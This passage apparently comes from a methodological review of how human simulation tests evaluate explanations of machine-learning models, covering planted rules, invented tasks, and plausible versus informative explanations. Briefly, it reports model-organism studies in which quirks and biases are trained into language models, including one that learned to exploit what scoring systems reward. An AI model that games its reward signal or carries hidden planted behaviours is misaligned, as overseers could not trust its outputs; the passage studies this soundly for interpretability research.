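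This design would suit human participants well. People have opinions about which cars are worth buying, but the researchers drew the models' rules at random, so participants who projected their own opinions onto a model should score only about 50% on average, even without balanced items.

### Choosing a rule

A planted rule has to conflict with people's own answers often enough to tell the two apart, but when there are only two labels, it shouldn't always conflict. The table shows this for the snow rule, assuming the participant recognises every animal.

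| How the participant predicts | 20% of items conflict | 50% conflict | All conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the animal | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Names the other animal | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Applies the snow rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With two labels, it is best if the rule conflicts with the correct answer on half the items. Researchers can do this by using equal numbers of wolves in snow, wolves without snow, huskies in snow and huskies without snow. When there are many possible answers, as with the last-word rule, the rule can conflict much more often, because participants have no single opposite answer to switch to.

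The rule should also be hard enough to find that explanations can help. In a pilot study with 30 people, *Two4Two* (2021) planted two biases in a classifier of invented animals. From examples of the classifier's outputs, 43% of participants noticed one bias and 47% noticed the other, so a good explanation could raise these figures and a bad one could lower them. If nobody can find the rule without help, as seems nearly true of the last-word rule, researchers can still detect a benefit but not harm.

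A test with one rule is not enough to rank explanation methods. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Saliency was among the least useful heatmaps for huskies and wolves but among the most useful in a third test, on leaves that most people can't name. The researchers suggest that some methods suit large features, such as a snowy background, and others suit fine details, such as leaf veins. González and colleagues tried two methods on one rule, so their result could reflect how well each method shows the last word of a question.

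Warning people that the model is odd may be enough to stop them from assuming it would answer as they do. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) varied this by telling only one of two groups that the model might rely on a misleading signal. Participants who see explanations and those who don't should get the same instructions. Otherwise, the effect of a warning could be mistaken for a benefit of the explanations.

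### Checking that the model learned the rule

Training a model on biased data doesn't guarantee that the model will use the bias. Sixt and colleagues checked this by changing one feature of an image at a time. They had designed their data so that an invented animal's colour helped to identify it when its legs, the main clue, were ambiguous. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of the classifier's outputs, while changing the colour flipped only 7.1%. The classifier used colour, but a participant who never noticed this would have lost little accuracy in a simulation test on ordinary images.

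This is one reason Sixt and colleagues asked people directly which of five features mattered. Colour was correctly identified as relevant by 59% of people who saw a grid of images sorted by the classifier's output, and by 82% of those who saw generated images of how an animal would have to change to alter the output. A study of a rule that rarely decides the output can ask such questions, or it can select the items where the rule does decide it.

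A check on ordinary items can also be misleading. If the snow rule and the true answer agree on 80% of photographs, a classifier that recognises animals but has learned nothing about snow will still match the rule 80% of the time. Researchers should therefore measure how often the model follows the rule on items where the rule gives the wrong answer.

They should also check that the behaviour stops when they remove the feature meant to trigger it. For example, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained medical models to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis in women, and tested them on cases with and without the triggering feature. Without this comparison, a model that gives everyone the diagnosis would seem to have learned the bias perfectly.

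To test whether a model has learned a more general disposition, researchers need to go beyond the training examples. Marks and colleagues held back five of their 52 preferences from training, and the model exploited those too. This suggests that it had learned a general tendency to do what the scoring systems reward, not just 47 separate habits.

How closely the model follows its rule also limits how well anyone can score. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their rules on more than 95% of validation cases. The last-word model had an F1 score of about 0.90 on its own rule, so even someone who knew the rule would have mispredicted some of its answers. Researchers should therefore report the score that someone who knew the rule perfectly would get.

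### From an artificial model to an ordinary one

Zhong and colleagues argue that failures on planted rules are informative because a tool that can't help anyone find a simple rule over ten facts is unlikely to help with a real model, whose reasons are more complex. This is plausible, but it assumes that planting a rule doesn't itself make the model harder to interpret.

Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that the training used to plant the rules had damaged their general abilities. The models' scores on a test of conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's. Most of the damage disappeared when the researchers planted the same rules with a gentler training method. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into words, tended to become more helpful for finding the rule in the models whose abilities recovered most. It was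 one of the tools that had seemed to give no reliable benefit.

Planting can also make interpretation too easy. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to plant the same three quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever military matters come up. They adjusted the training so that different versions of a model showed a quirk about equally often, but interpretation tools still revealed it far more readily in some versions than in others. The tools often did worst when the researchers had worked the quirk into the model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards. No training method consistently produced the easiest models to interpret across quirks and tools.

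These studies used language models as investigators or scored the tools' output automatically, so they don't show how much the training method would affect human participants. But a designer who wants to claim that an explanation helps people should plant the same rule in more than one way and check whether the explanation still helps.

An explanation gain on a planted rule shows that people can learn from the explanations when there is something simple to learn. An ordinary model may have nothing similar to find, so it may be best to test both models, with the same instructions and the same kinds of explanation and participant. If people learn nothing about either model, the explanations or the test may be at fault. If they learn the planted rule but can't predict the ordinary model's disagreement items, the test can evidently detect learning, and researchers can look for the problem in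 the ordinary model or in what the explanations show about it.

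## Choosing tasks on which participants have no answer of their own

A planted rule makes the model's output differ from the participant's own answer. Researchers can instead choose a task on which participants have no answer of their own. For example, a model might recommend lunch for a creature from another planet. Participants have no opinion about what the creature wants, so they can't predict the recommendation by projecting their own preferences onto the model.

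### Following rules for aliens and letters

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) used aliens for this reason in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, which tested which kinds of complexity make a set of rules hard to follow. Participants saw some facts about an alien and the rules that a machine-learning system supposedly used to choose its food, then picked a food that the system would recommend. They also judged whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and whether changing one fact about the alien would change that answer. In a medical version with the same logical structure, participants prescribed drugs.

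*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a longer account of the experiments, gives an example in which the system recommends dairy or vegetables for an alien that is calm, or that is grumpy on a rainy day. Each question was about a different alien, to discourage participants from applying what they had learned from earlier questions. A dictionary on the screen defined the categories, so participants didn't need to know, for example, that pasta is a grain. The drugs had invented names such as Aerove.

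Newly defined concepts slowed people down most, by up to about 20 seconds a question, but no kind of complexity had a clear effect on accuracy. The analysis included only 367 of the 900 people recruited, mainly because the others failed the practice questions.

These participants had the rules in front of them throughout. A correct answer shows that someone can carry out the rules, which is close to what Lipton meant by a simulatable model, but not that they have learned how the system behaves. To test that, researchers would have to hide the rules and keep the same alien from one question to the next.

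Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, used models with no real-world subject. The inputs were called a, b and c, and the output was yes or no. A thousand people worked out the answers of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network by following the calculations on the screen. They then predicted each model's answer if one input changed slightly. Half the correct answers were "yes", and half the changes altered the output, so neither guessing nor repeating the first answer would score above 50% on average.

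Among the 930 people in the analysis, 77% were right about the decision tree, 64% about the logistic regression and 60% about the neural network. After the change to the input, accuracy on the neural network was 54%, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing.

Scores on such tasks are easy to interpret because nobody has an opinion on whether a = −80 and b = 200 should produce a "yes". Assuming everyone either calculated correctly or guessed, 54% of people calculated the decision tree's first answer and 20% calculated the neural network's.

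### Spotting fake hotel reviews

Researchers can use an existing task instead of inventing one if people are bad at it. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, used models that tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People classify about 60% of these reviews correctly, while the two models got 88% and 90%. Arora and colleagues argue that participants therefore have no preconceived notions to confuse with their predictions of the model.

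But people who are bad at a task can still have opinions to project onto the model. A reader may feel sure, for example, that a gushing review is fake. Low human accuracy only makes projection a less accurate way to predict the model. If people's mistakes are unrelated to those of the better model, a version of BERT, they will agree with it on about 58% of reviews (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10). Participants who saw no explanations predicted this model's label 57% of the time, so they could have been projecting on every review.

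Explanations did not significantly improve these predictions. Across all groups and both models, accuracy ranged from 53% to 60.5%, even though participants could edit the training reviews and watch the model's confidence change as they typed.

The same participants also tried to edit each review to make the model less confident in its label, without changing the guest's experience of the hotel. During training, one group had seen highlighted words and lists of the 20 words most strongly associated with each label. The researchers took both from a simpler model trained to imitate BERT. In the test, which showed no explanations, this group changed the model's label for 32% of reviews, compared with 12% for people who had never seen explanations. But the group was no better at predicting labels, with 56% correct compared with 57% for people without explanations.

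A participant who remembers a few words that push the model towards "fake" can delete them to lower its confidence. To predict the label, she also has to judge whether those words outweigh the rest of the review, so a simulation test can miss knowledge that people can use. The editing task also guards against projection, because people without explanations presumably based their edits on their own ideas about fake reviews, and those edits rarely worked.

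### Predicting apartment prices

González and colleagues say that synthetic data from fictitious domains effectively controls for belief bias. They group *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) with the studies that used aliens and letters. But participants in that study had answers of their own. It used apartments in New York City, all but one of them real, and the researchers chose house prices partly because the subject is familiar.

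In the first experiment, people saw an apartment's features and guessed what price a model would estimate. They then saw the model's estimate and gave their own. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its outputs. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's estimates most accurately, since the formula was short enough that they could do the arithmetic. Their own opinions about prices can't explain this advantage, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random and everyone saw the same apartments and estimates.

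Two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms were the most useful for detecting projection. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. A participant who projected a sensible valuation onto the model would have guessed too low. However, the main result on guessing the model's estimates covers only the ten ordinary apartments, where a good judge of prices could often come close to the model's estimate without knowing the formula.

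Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the odd apartments to test whether people would correct the model. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who didn't. So the people who best predicted the model on ordinary apartments were no better at noticing its mistake. The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the strange layout, and the difference nearly disappeared when they pointed out the layout.

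In another experiment, the researchers asked people to estimate the prices of all the apartments before mentioning the model. Participants who saw the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Giving their own estimates first may have made people look more carefully, and it could do the same in other studies that collect participants' own answers first. The experiment measured how far people followed the model rather than how well they could predict it. A study that asked for people's own estimates first and then for predictions of the model could use the regression described earlier to separate projection from tracking.

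### Working out how a feed ranks posts

The largest study of this kind asked people to discover hidden rules. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, had 1,250 people predict how an algorithm would rank political posts from Twitter/X. Each person saw output from one of 25 algorithms, with about 50 people per algorithm. Participants had no reason to hold an opinion about which post an unknown algorithm would put first.

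Participants began by studying a feed for at least a minute. Half the posts came from the top eighth of the algorithm's ranking and half from the bottom eighth. Each post showed its text, its date and its numbers of likes, views, replies and retweets. For each of ten pairs of posts, participants then chose the one they thought the algorithm would rank higher, and learned whether they were right. The test was 30 more pairs without feedback. Guessing between the two posts in each pair would score 50% on average. Afterwards, participants described how they thought the algorithm worked.

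The researchers expected people to predict an algorithm well only if it met three conditions. The concept behind the algorithm had to come to mind readily (availability) and form a single idea (compactness), and the algorithm had to apply the concept as the person would (alignment). The table shows how they classified some of the rules.

| Rule for ranking posts | Comes to mind | Forms one idea | Applied as a person would |
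|---|---|---|---|
| Most likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best writing, as rated by GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Largest share of odd digits in the like, view and other counts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Best or worst writing first, depending on the number of likes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most likes, with some posts' positions swapped at random | Yes | Yes | No |
| A rating of how caring the post is, combined with its share of commas | No | No | No |

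People predicted 85% of rankings correctly when a rule met all three conditions and 54% when it didn't. Even the hardest of the five rules that met all three averaged 79.6%, while the easiest of the other 20 averaged 61.6%. The amount of computation a rule required mattered little. People could predict a large language model's ratings of writing quality fairly well, but not rankings based on the number of commas.

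In Popowski and colleagues' regression, the interaction between the three conditions had a coefficient of 1.826. Meeting all three together multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 6.2, on top of the effects of each condition and each pair. None of the single or pairwise effects was statistically significant. The researchers describe 6.2 as the odds ratio between rules that met all the conditions and rules that met none, but that ratio depends on all seven coefficients, which together give about nine.

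The researchers had already tested all five successful rules in an earlier version of the study, so they had good reason to expect high scores on them. The result is better evidence that people struggle with many kinds of odd or complicated rules than that every rule meeting the three conditions will be easy to predict.

The third condition also lets participants use their own answers. Once a participant realises that the algorithm favours good writing, she has to judge which of two posts is better written, and she will be right whenever her judgement matches GPT-4o's. She is projecting, but only after finding out what the algorithm judges. In a test with film reviews, by contrast, the researchers tell participants at the outset that the model decides whether a review is positive.

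### High scores from the wrong rule

Many participants never found the right concept but still scored well. In the whole experiment, 8% of people (about 100) scored 80% or more while describing a rule that matched the true one poorly or not at all. Only 133 people described a rule that matched it well. Even if all 133 scored at least 80%, about two in five of the high scorers had the wrong idea of what the algorithm was doing.

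Participants could predict the algorithm's choices while being wrong about its rule because features of posts tend to go together. A post with many likes usually has many retweets too, so someone who thinks the algorithm counts retweets will often predict correctly when it actually counts likes. The researchers calculated how often rules based on other features would lead to the same choices as the true rule.

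| True rule | What a participant might use instead | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Most likes | Retweets, replies or views | 100% |
| Best writing | Least toxic | 85% |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Most right-wing | 79% |
| Most factual in tone | Least toxic | 77% |
| Most recent | Most right-wing | 72% |

A participant who always picked the less toxic post would therefore score 85% on the writing-quality rule, the same as people's average on the five predictable rules. Some shortcuts worked only because of which posts happened to be in the sample. Two people scored almost perfectly on a rule that counted first-person pronouns by ranking posts lower if they were 15 to 17 days old. Another person reached 87% on the rule that combined likes, retweets and views by choosing the post with fewer words.

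The design made such shortcuts more effective. Every pair contrasted a post near the top of the ranking with one near the bottom, and when two posts are that far apart on likes, the one with more likes will nearly always have more retweets too. Pairs in which one post had more likes and the other more retweets would have distinguished the two rules.

In an earlier version of the study, people predicted a rule based on likes divided by views better than expected, yet many described rules that had nothing to do with that ratio. Accuracy fell when the researchers repeated the test with posts chosen so that the ratio no longer correlated with those other rules. They left the ratio rule out of the final experiment, partly because of the correlations and partly because it was unclear whether a ratio of two features counts as a single idea.

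Participants have no answers of their own to an invented task, but they could still use a simple rule to predict the model's answers. For each simple rule they might adopt, a researcher can calculate a baseline, which is the score the rule would earn on the test items. If a baseline is well above chance, participants can reach it without finding the true rule.

### Asking participants to state the rule

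A test score measures only how often a participant's choices matched the algorithm's. All rules that make the same choices on those 30 pairs earn the same score, so the researcher can't tell from it whether a participant found the likes rule or settled on retweets. But if the participant says "it puts posts with more retweets first", the researcher knows what she will predict when one post has more likes and the other has more retweets, even if the test contained no such pair.

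In the experiment by Popowski and colleagues, two researchers rated how well every description matched the true rule, from 0 to 3, and their ratings agreed closely. People whose description matched completely scored 97.5% on average, and those with a strong match scored 90%. People whose description was completely wrong averaged 55%, so most wrong rules predicted poorly. Participants rarely had trouble applying the right rule once they found it. Only eight of the roughly 1,000 people who saw one of the 20 harder rules described it well.

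Descriptions also have weaknesses. Someone may recognise a pattern without being able to put it into words, or invent a reason afterwards. Many participants' descriptions were also too vague to test. One participant thought that the ranking "had something to do with views, retweets, date posted" and whether the post was about Trump or Biden, but didn't say how these fitted together. This is hard to disprove, because some combination of those features would explain almost any ranking.

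A researcher can check whether a participant used the rule she describes by applying that rule to the test pairs. Suppose a participant says that shorter posts come first, and she chose the shorter post in 28 of the 30 pairs. Her description is then probably accurate, whether or not the algorithm uses length. If she chose the shorter post in only 16, she was doing something else. Testing her on a few more pairs where her rule and the algorithm's give different answers would show how far her predictions carry over to new cases. It is best to ask for the description after the main test, so that putting a rule into words doesn't change how she predicts.

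### From favourite answers to favourite rules

People who have no answer of their own to project still bring expectations about how algorithms work. Among participants whose algorithm ignored likes, views, replies and retweets, 44% believed that it used them. Smaller shares wrongly named the time of posting (19%), political leaning (17%) and controversy (6%). These people projected a rule onto the whole task, whereas people who assumed that GPT-4o would share their own economic choices projected an answer to each item.

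The instructions may have encouraged some of this. They told participants to look at the text and at "displayed features, such as engagement and time posted", all of which could be involved. After reading that, a participant might well have named likes or dates without ever having thought about how feeds work. A comparison group with neutral instructions would show how much of the 44% came from people's own expectations.

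Feedback didn't always make participants give up a favourite rule. More than 50 described adding features when a practice question proved them wrong. One started with the time of posting, got a few pairs wrong, and concluded that the algorithm used engagement as well. Participants who add features in this way can keep their original rule after any number of errors, which may be why many learned so little from ten practice questions.

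Before running a test like this, a researcher could ask a pilot group to list the rules they would expect, without showing them any of the algorithm's output. She could then choose pairs so that each common guess scores about 50%, just as she would balance agreement and disagreement items. The pilot can't cover every rule people might think of, so participants should still describe the one they used.

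### What invented tasks leave out

Participants have no answers of their own to project onto the model in an invented task, so their scores depend on how much they can learn about it. In the mixture formula, the score estimates *u* with *q* held at zero. But to predict an ordinary model, people also have to give up their own answers where the model's differ. They might learn a great deal about alien diets from one kind of explanation, yet still not believe, when given the same kind of explanation, that an image classifier has mistaken a barn for a flagpole.

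Invented tasks also prevent participants from using background knowledge that would help them. A doctor who learns that a model treats asthma as a sign of lower risk from pneumonia can see that something is wrong. If the explanation showed only that input *f* lowers the output, she would have no reason to be suspicious and might find the explanation harder to remember. A low score on an invented task can therefore result from unfamiliar material as well as from a poor explanation.

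Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their lettered data doesn't test a model in the domain where people would use it. Lage and colleagues leave it to future work to connect their tasks with finding errors and deciding whether to trust a model. Popowski and colleagues point out that detecting errors may require knowing how an algorithm works internally, which people don't need to know to predict its usual behaviour.

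A study could measure the effect of familiar names by giving two groups the same rule under different names. One group would predict whether a model buys a car from its price, age and mileage, and the other would see the same numbers labelled *a*, *b* and *c*. Lage and colleagues did much the same when they gave their recipes and prescriptions identical logic. If an explanation helped only the group with letters, people could evidently learn the rule from it, and opinions about cars probably kept the other group from doing so. If it helped only the group with cars, the familiar names might have made the rule easier to grasp, or the explanation might have convinced people that the model would choose the same cars they would. Scores on the disagreement items would distinguish between these two possibilities.

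## Telling an informative explanation from a merely plausible one

In a simulation test, people may see explanations of some of a model's outputs and then predict its outputs for new inputs. The explanations can raise their scores without giving them any true information about the model.

1. If the explanations are plausible, they make her surer that the model will give whatever answer she finds sensible.
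2. She therefore predicts her own answer more often.
3. On agreement items, her own answer is the model's output, so her score rises whether or not the explanations are faithful.
4. On disagreement items her score falls, but if these are rare, the rise outweighs the fall.

So where people and the model usually agree, a simulation test can reward explanations for being plausible.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, suggest why plausible explanations might have this effect. A heatmap of a brain scan shows a doctor only which regions influenced the model's grading of a tumour. If she would have looked at the same regions, she fills in the reasoning from her own knowledge, for example that a region shows enhancement, which indicates a high-grade tumour. She may then credit the model with her own reasoning. When the map highlights a region she didn't expect, she has no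 such reasoning to add. In an earlier study, Jin and Hamarneh found that neurosurgeons preferred maps that missed some important regions to maps that included irrelevant ones.

The argument applies when participants see explanations for other inputs, as they did in the tests by Hase and Bansal. An explanation of the output they have to predict may reveal the answer, which would raise their scores on disagreement items too.

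### An example in which the ranking flips

In the made-up example below, explanation A is plausible but uninformative, while explanation B teaches people something about how the model decides.

| | Agreement items | Disagreement items | Total at 90% agreement | Total at 50% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85% | 30% | 79.5% | 57.5% |
| Explanation A | 95% | 15% | 87.0% | 55.0% |
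| Explanation B | 85% | 70% | 83.5% | 77.5% |

On a test with 90% agreement, A gains 7.5 points and B gains 4, so a researcher who looked only at total scores would recommend A. With 50% agreement, A loses 2.5 points and B gains 20. If *a* is the agreement rate,

gain from A = 0.10 × *a* − 0.15 × (1 − *a*)

gain from B = 0.40 × (1 − *a*)

The gains are equal when *a* is about 0.85. Above that, the uninformative explanation, A, produces the larger gain. A also beats no explanation whenever agreement is above 60%, so it would look useful on many ordinary tests.

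Rescaling the gains doesn't change the ranking. Mayne and colleagues divide each gain by the largest possible gain, because a high starting score leaves less room to improve. On the test with 90% agreement, A's rescaled gain is 37% and B's is 20%.

The regression described earlier does distinguish the two explanations. With the labels coded as +1 and −1, people without explanations have a projection coefficient *b* of 0.55 and a tracking coefficient *c* of 0.15. Explanation A raises *b* to 0.80 and lowers *c* to 0.10, while Explanation B lowers *b* to 0.15 and raises *c* to 0.55. These coefficients are the same at any agreement rate, but a researcher needs participants' own answers to calculate them.

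### Why a group without explanations doesn't settle the matter

Many studies include a group that sees no explanations. In the example, both A and B beat that group on the test with 90% agreement, so the comparison shows that each explanation had an effect but not what people learned.

Explanations can also help people do the task. In an example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 answers "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. Its explanation is that Casablanca is in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A participant who thought Casablanca was in Spain will learn where it is, and will then better predict GPT-4's answers to other questions about the city, such as whether its shops take euros. But her predictions will improve just as much for any other model that correctly places Casablanca in Morocco.

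Sometimes an explanation helps even more directly. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used a language model as the participant and gave it other models' step-by-step reasoning about short passages. One question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. According to the model's reasoning, the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but not an Eastern one. Anyone who reads that can see that the question has no answer and correctly predict that the model will decline to answer. One model's reasoning also helped to predict other models' answers, so it must have been useful partly because it gave information about the task.

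An explanation can even help by revealing what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues, who also used language models as participants, replaced label names such as "surgeon" with codes such as "Class_0". A control explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which code produced higher scores than any of the real concept-based explanations they tested, although it contained nothing about how the classifier decides.

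### Comparing plausibility with predictive value

Chen and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that plausible explanations may not help people predict a model. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer yes-or-no questions and explain their answers. Language models then wrote ten follow-up questions for each explanation, and people judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. The researchers defined an explanation's precision as the share of these implied answers that matched the model's actual answers.

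Precision averaged about 80%. In the Casablanca example, the explanation implies that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't. People's explanations of their own answers had a precision of 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4's explanations of the same questions.

The study had no group that predicted without explanations, so it is hard to tell how much the explanations contributed to that 80%. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If they did equally well on the follow-up questions, someone who knew the right answers and always predicted that the models would give them too would have been right about 76% of the time without reading any explanations.

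The researchers also had people rate how plausible each explanation was, based on its factual correctness and coherence. Each question had four explanations, because two models each explained their answer in two ways. Across those four, the correlation between plausibility and precision averaged 0.012 or 0.021, depending on the type of correlation. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at nearly 0.4, so Chen and colleagues argue that noisy ratings can't account for the near-zero correlation between plausibility and precision.

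But the precision scores were noisy too. Only about six in ten follow-up questions had an implied answer, so each explanation's score rested on roughly six answers. With six answers, a precision of 80% has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Noise of that size can greatly shrink the measured correlation, so the study is good evidence against a strong link between plausibility and precision but not against a modest one.

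To check that their test could detect a bad explanation, Chen and colleagues took questions the model had answered correctly and made it justify the other answer. These explanations had a precision of 38.2%, compared with 83.4% for the normal ones. The test can evidently detect something, but an argument for a wrong answer is usually implausible as well as unfaithful, and the drop doesn't show which flaw lowered the precision. The drop also suggests that the near-zero correlation holds only among ordinary explanations, since including the forced ones would probably have made it clearly positive.

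A stronger check would take questions the model got wrong and have it justify the right answer. Those explanations would be unfaithful but probably more plausible than the real ones. If precision still fell, it would depend on what the model does, not only on what people find sensible.

In 2020, Hase and Bansal compared students' ratings of explanations with how accurately the students predicted the model. In their counterfactual tests, students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on how well it showed "why the system thought what it did". For a rating of 5 instead of 4, the expected change in accuracy was between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for income records. The composite explanations were among the highest rated in both tasks but produced no clear gain in accuracy in either.

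Hase and Bansal point out that they have not shown ratings and accuracy to be unrelated. At the top of those ranges, students would be about 15 points more accurate after an explanation they rated 6 than after one they rated 3, which would make ratings quite useful. The ratings weren't entirely misleading, since LIME had both the highest average rating and the largest gain on income records.

An overall correlation near zero could also mean that plausible explanations help people predict the model when they agree with its answer and mislead them when they disagree, with the two effects cancelling out. Detecting this would require comparing participants' predictions with their own answers, which neither study did.

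### Placebo explanations

Researchers can also give some participants a placebo that looks like an explanation but contains no information about the output. The idea goes back to Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found in 1978 that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits, with a calculator providing the correct answers. After each practice question, one group saw informative explanations, another saw placebos that told them nothing new, and a third saw no explanations. In a later test without explanations, the informative group made smaller errors than the placebo group, which did no better than the group that had seen no explanations. Yet people rated the placebos as satisfying as the informative explanations. Because the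 calculator was always right, people who learned the task also learned to predict the calculator, so the study can't separate knowledge of the task from knowledge of the calculator.

Giving some participants a placebo explanation can reveal that people are relying on a shortcut elsewhere on the screen. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people which of two models would predict Airbnb prices more accurately. Participants saw bar charts of how much each feature supposedly mattered. Some saw random bars, while others saw bars from ridge or lasso regression, two kinds of linear model, or from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features behind it.

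| Features in the data | Random bars (placebo) | Ridge | Lasso | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer, all numeric | 49.5% | 55.1% | 54.1% | 52.6% |
| More, some categorical | 60.2% | 46.7% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Overall | 54.8% | 50.9% | 54.2% | 61.6% |

With more features, people who saw random bars still chose the better model 60% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants picked the model with the smaller error shown on screen, which would have been right in six of the ten examples. People who saw SHAP explanations were right 69.5% of the time, which is almost twenty points above chance but only about nine points above the placebo. Participants chose between models rather than predicting outputs, but a simulation test can contain similar shortcuts.

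*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used placebos to test explanations that had already been rated highly for quality. Language models turned SHAP values into prose explaining forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The same models then stood in for human readers and, in one task, estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 45.0% of the time with no prose, 47.9% with the real explanation and 45.8% with the placebo, an explanation of a different week's forecast. Both kinds of prose slightly raised the models' stated confidence, although the increase with the placebo could be due to chance.

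The prose explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the study's five tasks. In the task closest to what this report calls a simulation test, readers judged whether changing an input would raise the forecast, lower it or leave it about the same. They were right 53% of the time without the prose and 58% with it, and the study was too small to rule out a real benefit of that size. Readers had the SHAP values in every condition, so the results show how little the prose added to those values, not that the values themselves were useless.

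### The pattern of explanation A in real data

In another task in the study by Lukassen and colleagues, readers judged whether each forecast was reliable. Some forecasts came from normal inputs and others from inputs the researchers had corrupted. The results followed much the same pattern as explanation A. With the explanations, readers accepted 98.3% of the normal forecasts, compared with 95.0% without them, a rise that may be due to chance. But they caught only 15% of the corrupted ones, down from 30%. The explanations would raise overall accuracy by about 1.5 points if 90% of forecasts were normal, but lower it by about 6 points if half were.

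In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati found hints of the same pattern in people. Their participants, who had finished high school, judged whether an AI had correctly answered difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the AI's answers were wrong. The shares of wrong answers that participants rejected, given below, follow from the accuracies reported in the paper.

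| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 47% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 45% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 53% |

Palod and colleagues call the one-sided arguments and the reasoning "persuasive but not informative", because they mainly made people more willing to accept any answer. Only the arguments for and against improved both figures. With 25 people per group and eight answers each, the small differences on wrong answers could easily be due to chance. But González, Bansal and colleagues reported a similar problem with more than 500 people in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020). Explanations helped people judge a question-answering system overall, but some kinds often led them to accept wrong answers.

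Participants in these studies judged whether a model was right instead of predicting its output. The studies therefore support only the claim that plausible explanations make people surer of a model in general, and don't directly show that such explanations make people project more often.

The GPT models that Chen and colleagues tested are now obsolete. Newer models' explanations do help with prediction, at least when other language models do the predicting. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that every model's explanations raised predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. However, predictors got most of that benefit even when the explanations came from a different model that had given the same answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested models trained to explain their own behaviour. Their explanations were confident, specific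 and often wrong, and helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.

### Replies to the argument

In the example with 90% agreement, A is the better explanation for a user who only needs to predict the model, not to know how it works. It leads her to correct predictions 87% of the time, compared with 83.5% for B. But she would be right 90% of the time if she ignored both explanations and always predicted her own answer, so a note that the model nearly always agrees with her would serve her better than either.

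She may also care more about some errors than others. In 100 predictions, A leads to 4.5 errors on agreement items and 8.5 on disagreement items, while B leads to 13.5 and 3. B is therefore better than A if she weights a missed disagreement more than about 1.6 times as heavily as a missed agreement. A is better than pure projection only if she weights missed disagreements at least three times as heavily, and at that weight B is better than A. With these scores, A is never the best choice, whatever the agreement rate or the weights.

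A second reply, that plausible explanations do no harm where the person and the model agree, is true by definition if the only concern is predicting the output on those items. But the person doesn't know in advance which items those are, and an explanation of one can mislead her about the next case.

In one example from Mayne and colleagues, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. Someone who shares that principle would find the explanation convincing. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five of the study's predictors to the wrong answer.

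Hong and Roth found similar cases in their study of people predicting GPT-4's answers. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how a plausible detail that has no bearing on the model's next answer can lead people to abandon a correct prediction.

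The second reply would be stronger if explanations were plausible only when the model gave a sensible answer. Jin and colleagues argue that developers should aim for this, so that people can take a strange explanation as a sign of a likely mistake. A participant could then use plausibility to decide when to stop projecting. LIME's explanation of the "pretty much sucks" review provides such a sign, because the low weight on "sucks" looks wrong to most readers. Plausibility becomes a problem when explanations are equally plausible whatever the model does.

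Counterfactual edits that change a model's output don't necessarily create disagreement between the model and the participant, because an edit can also change the participant's own answer, as with the edited film reviews. Suppose a model's output changes on 50 of 100 edited inputs, and the participant's own answer matches the new output on 90 of the 100. Predicting no change would score 50%, while projection would score 90%.

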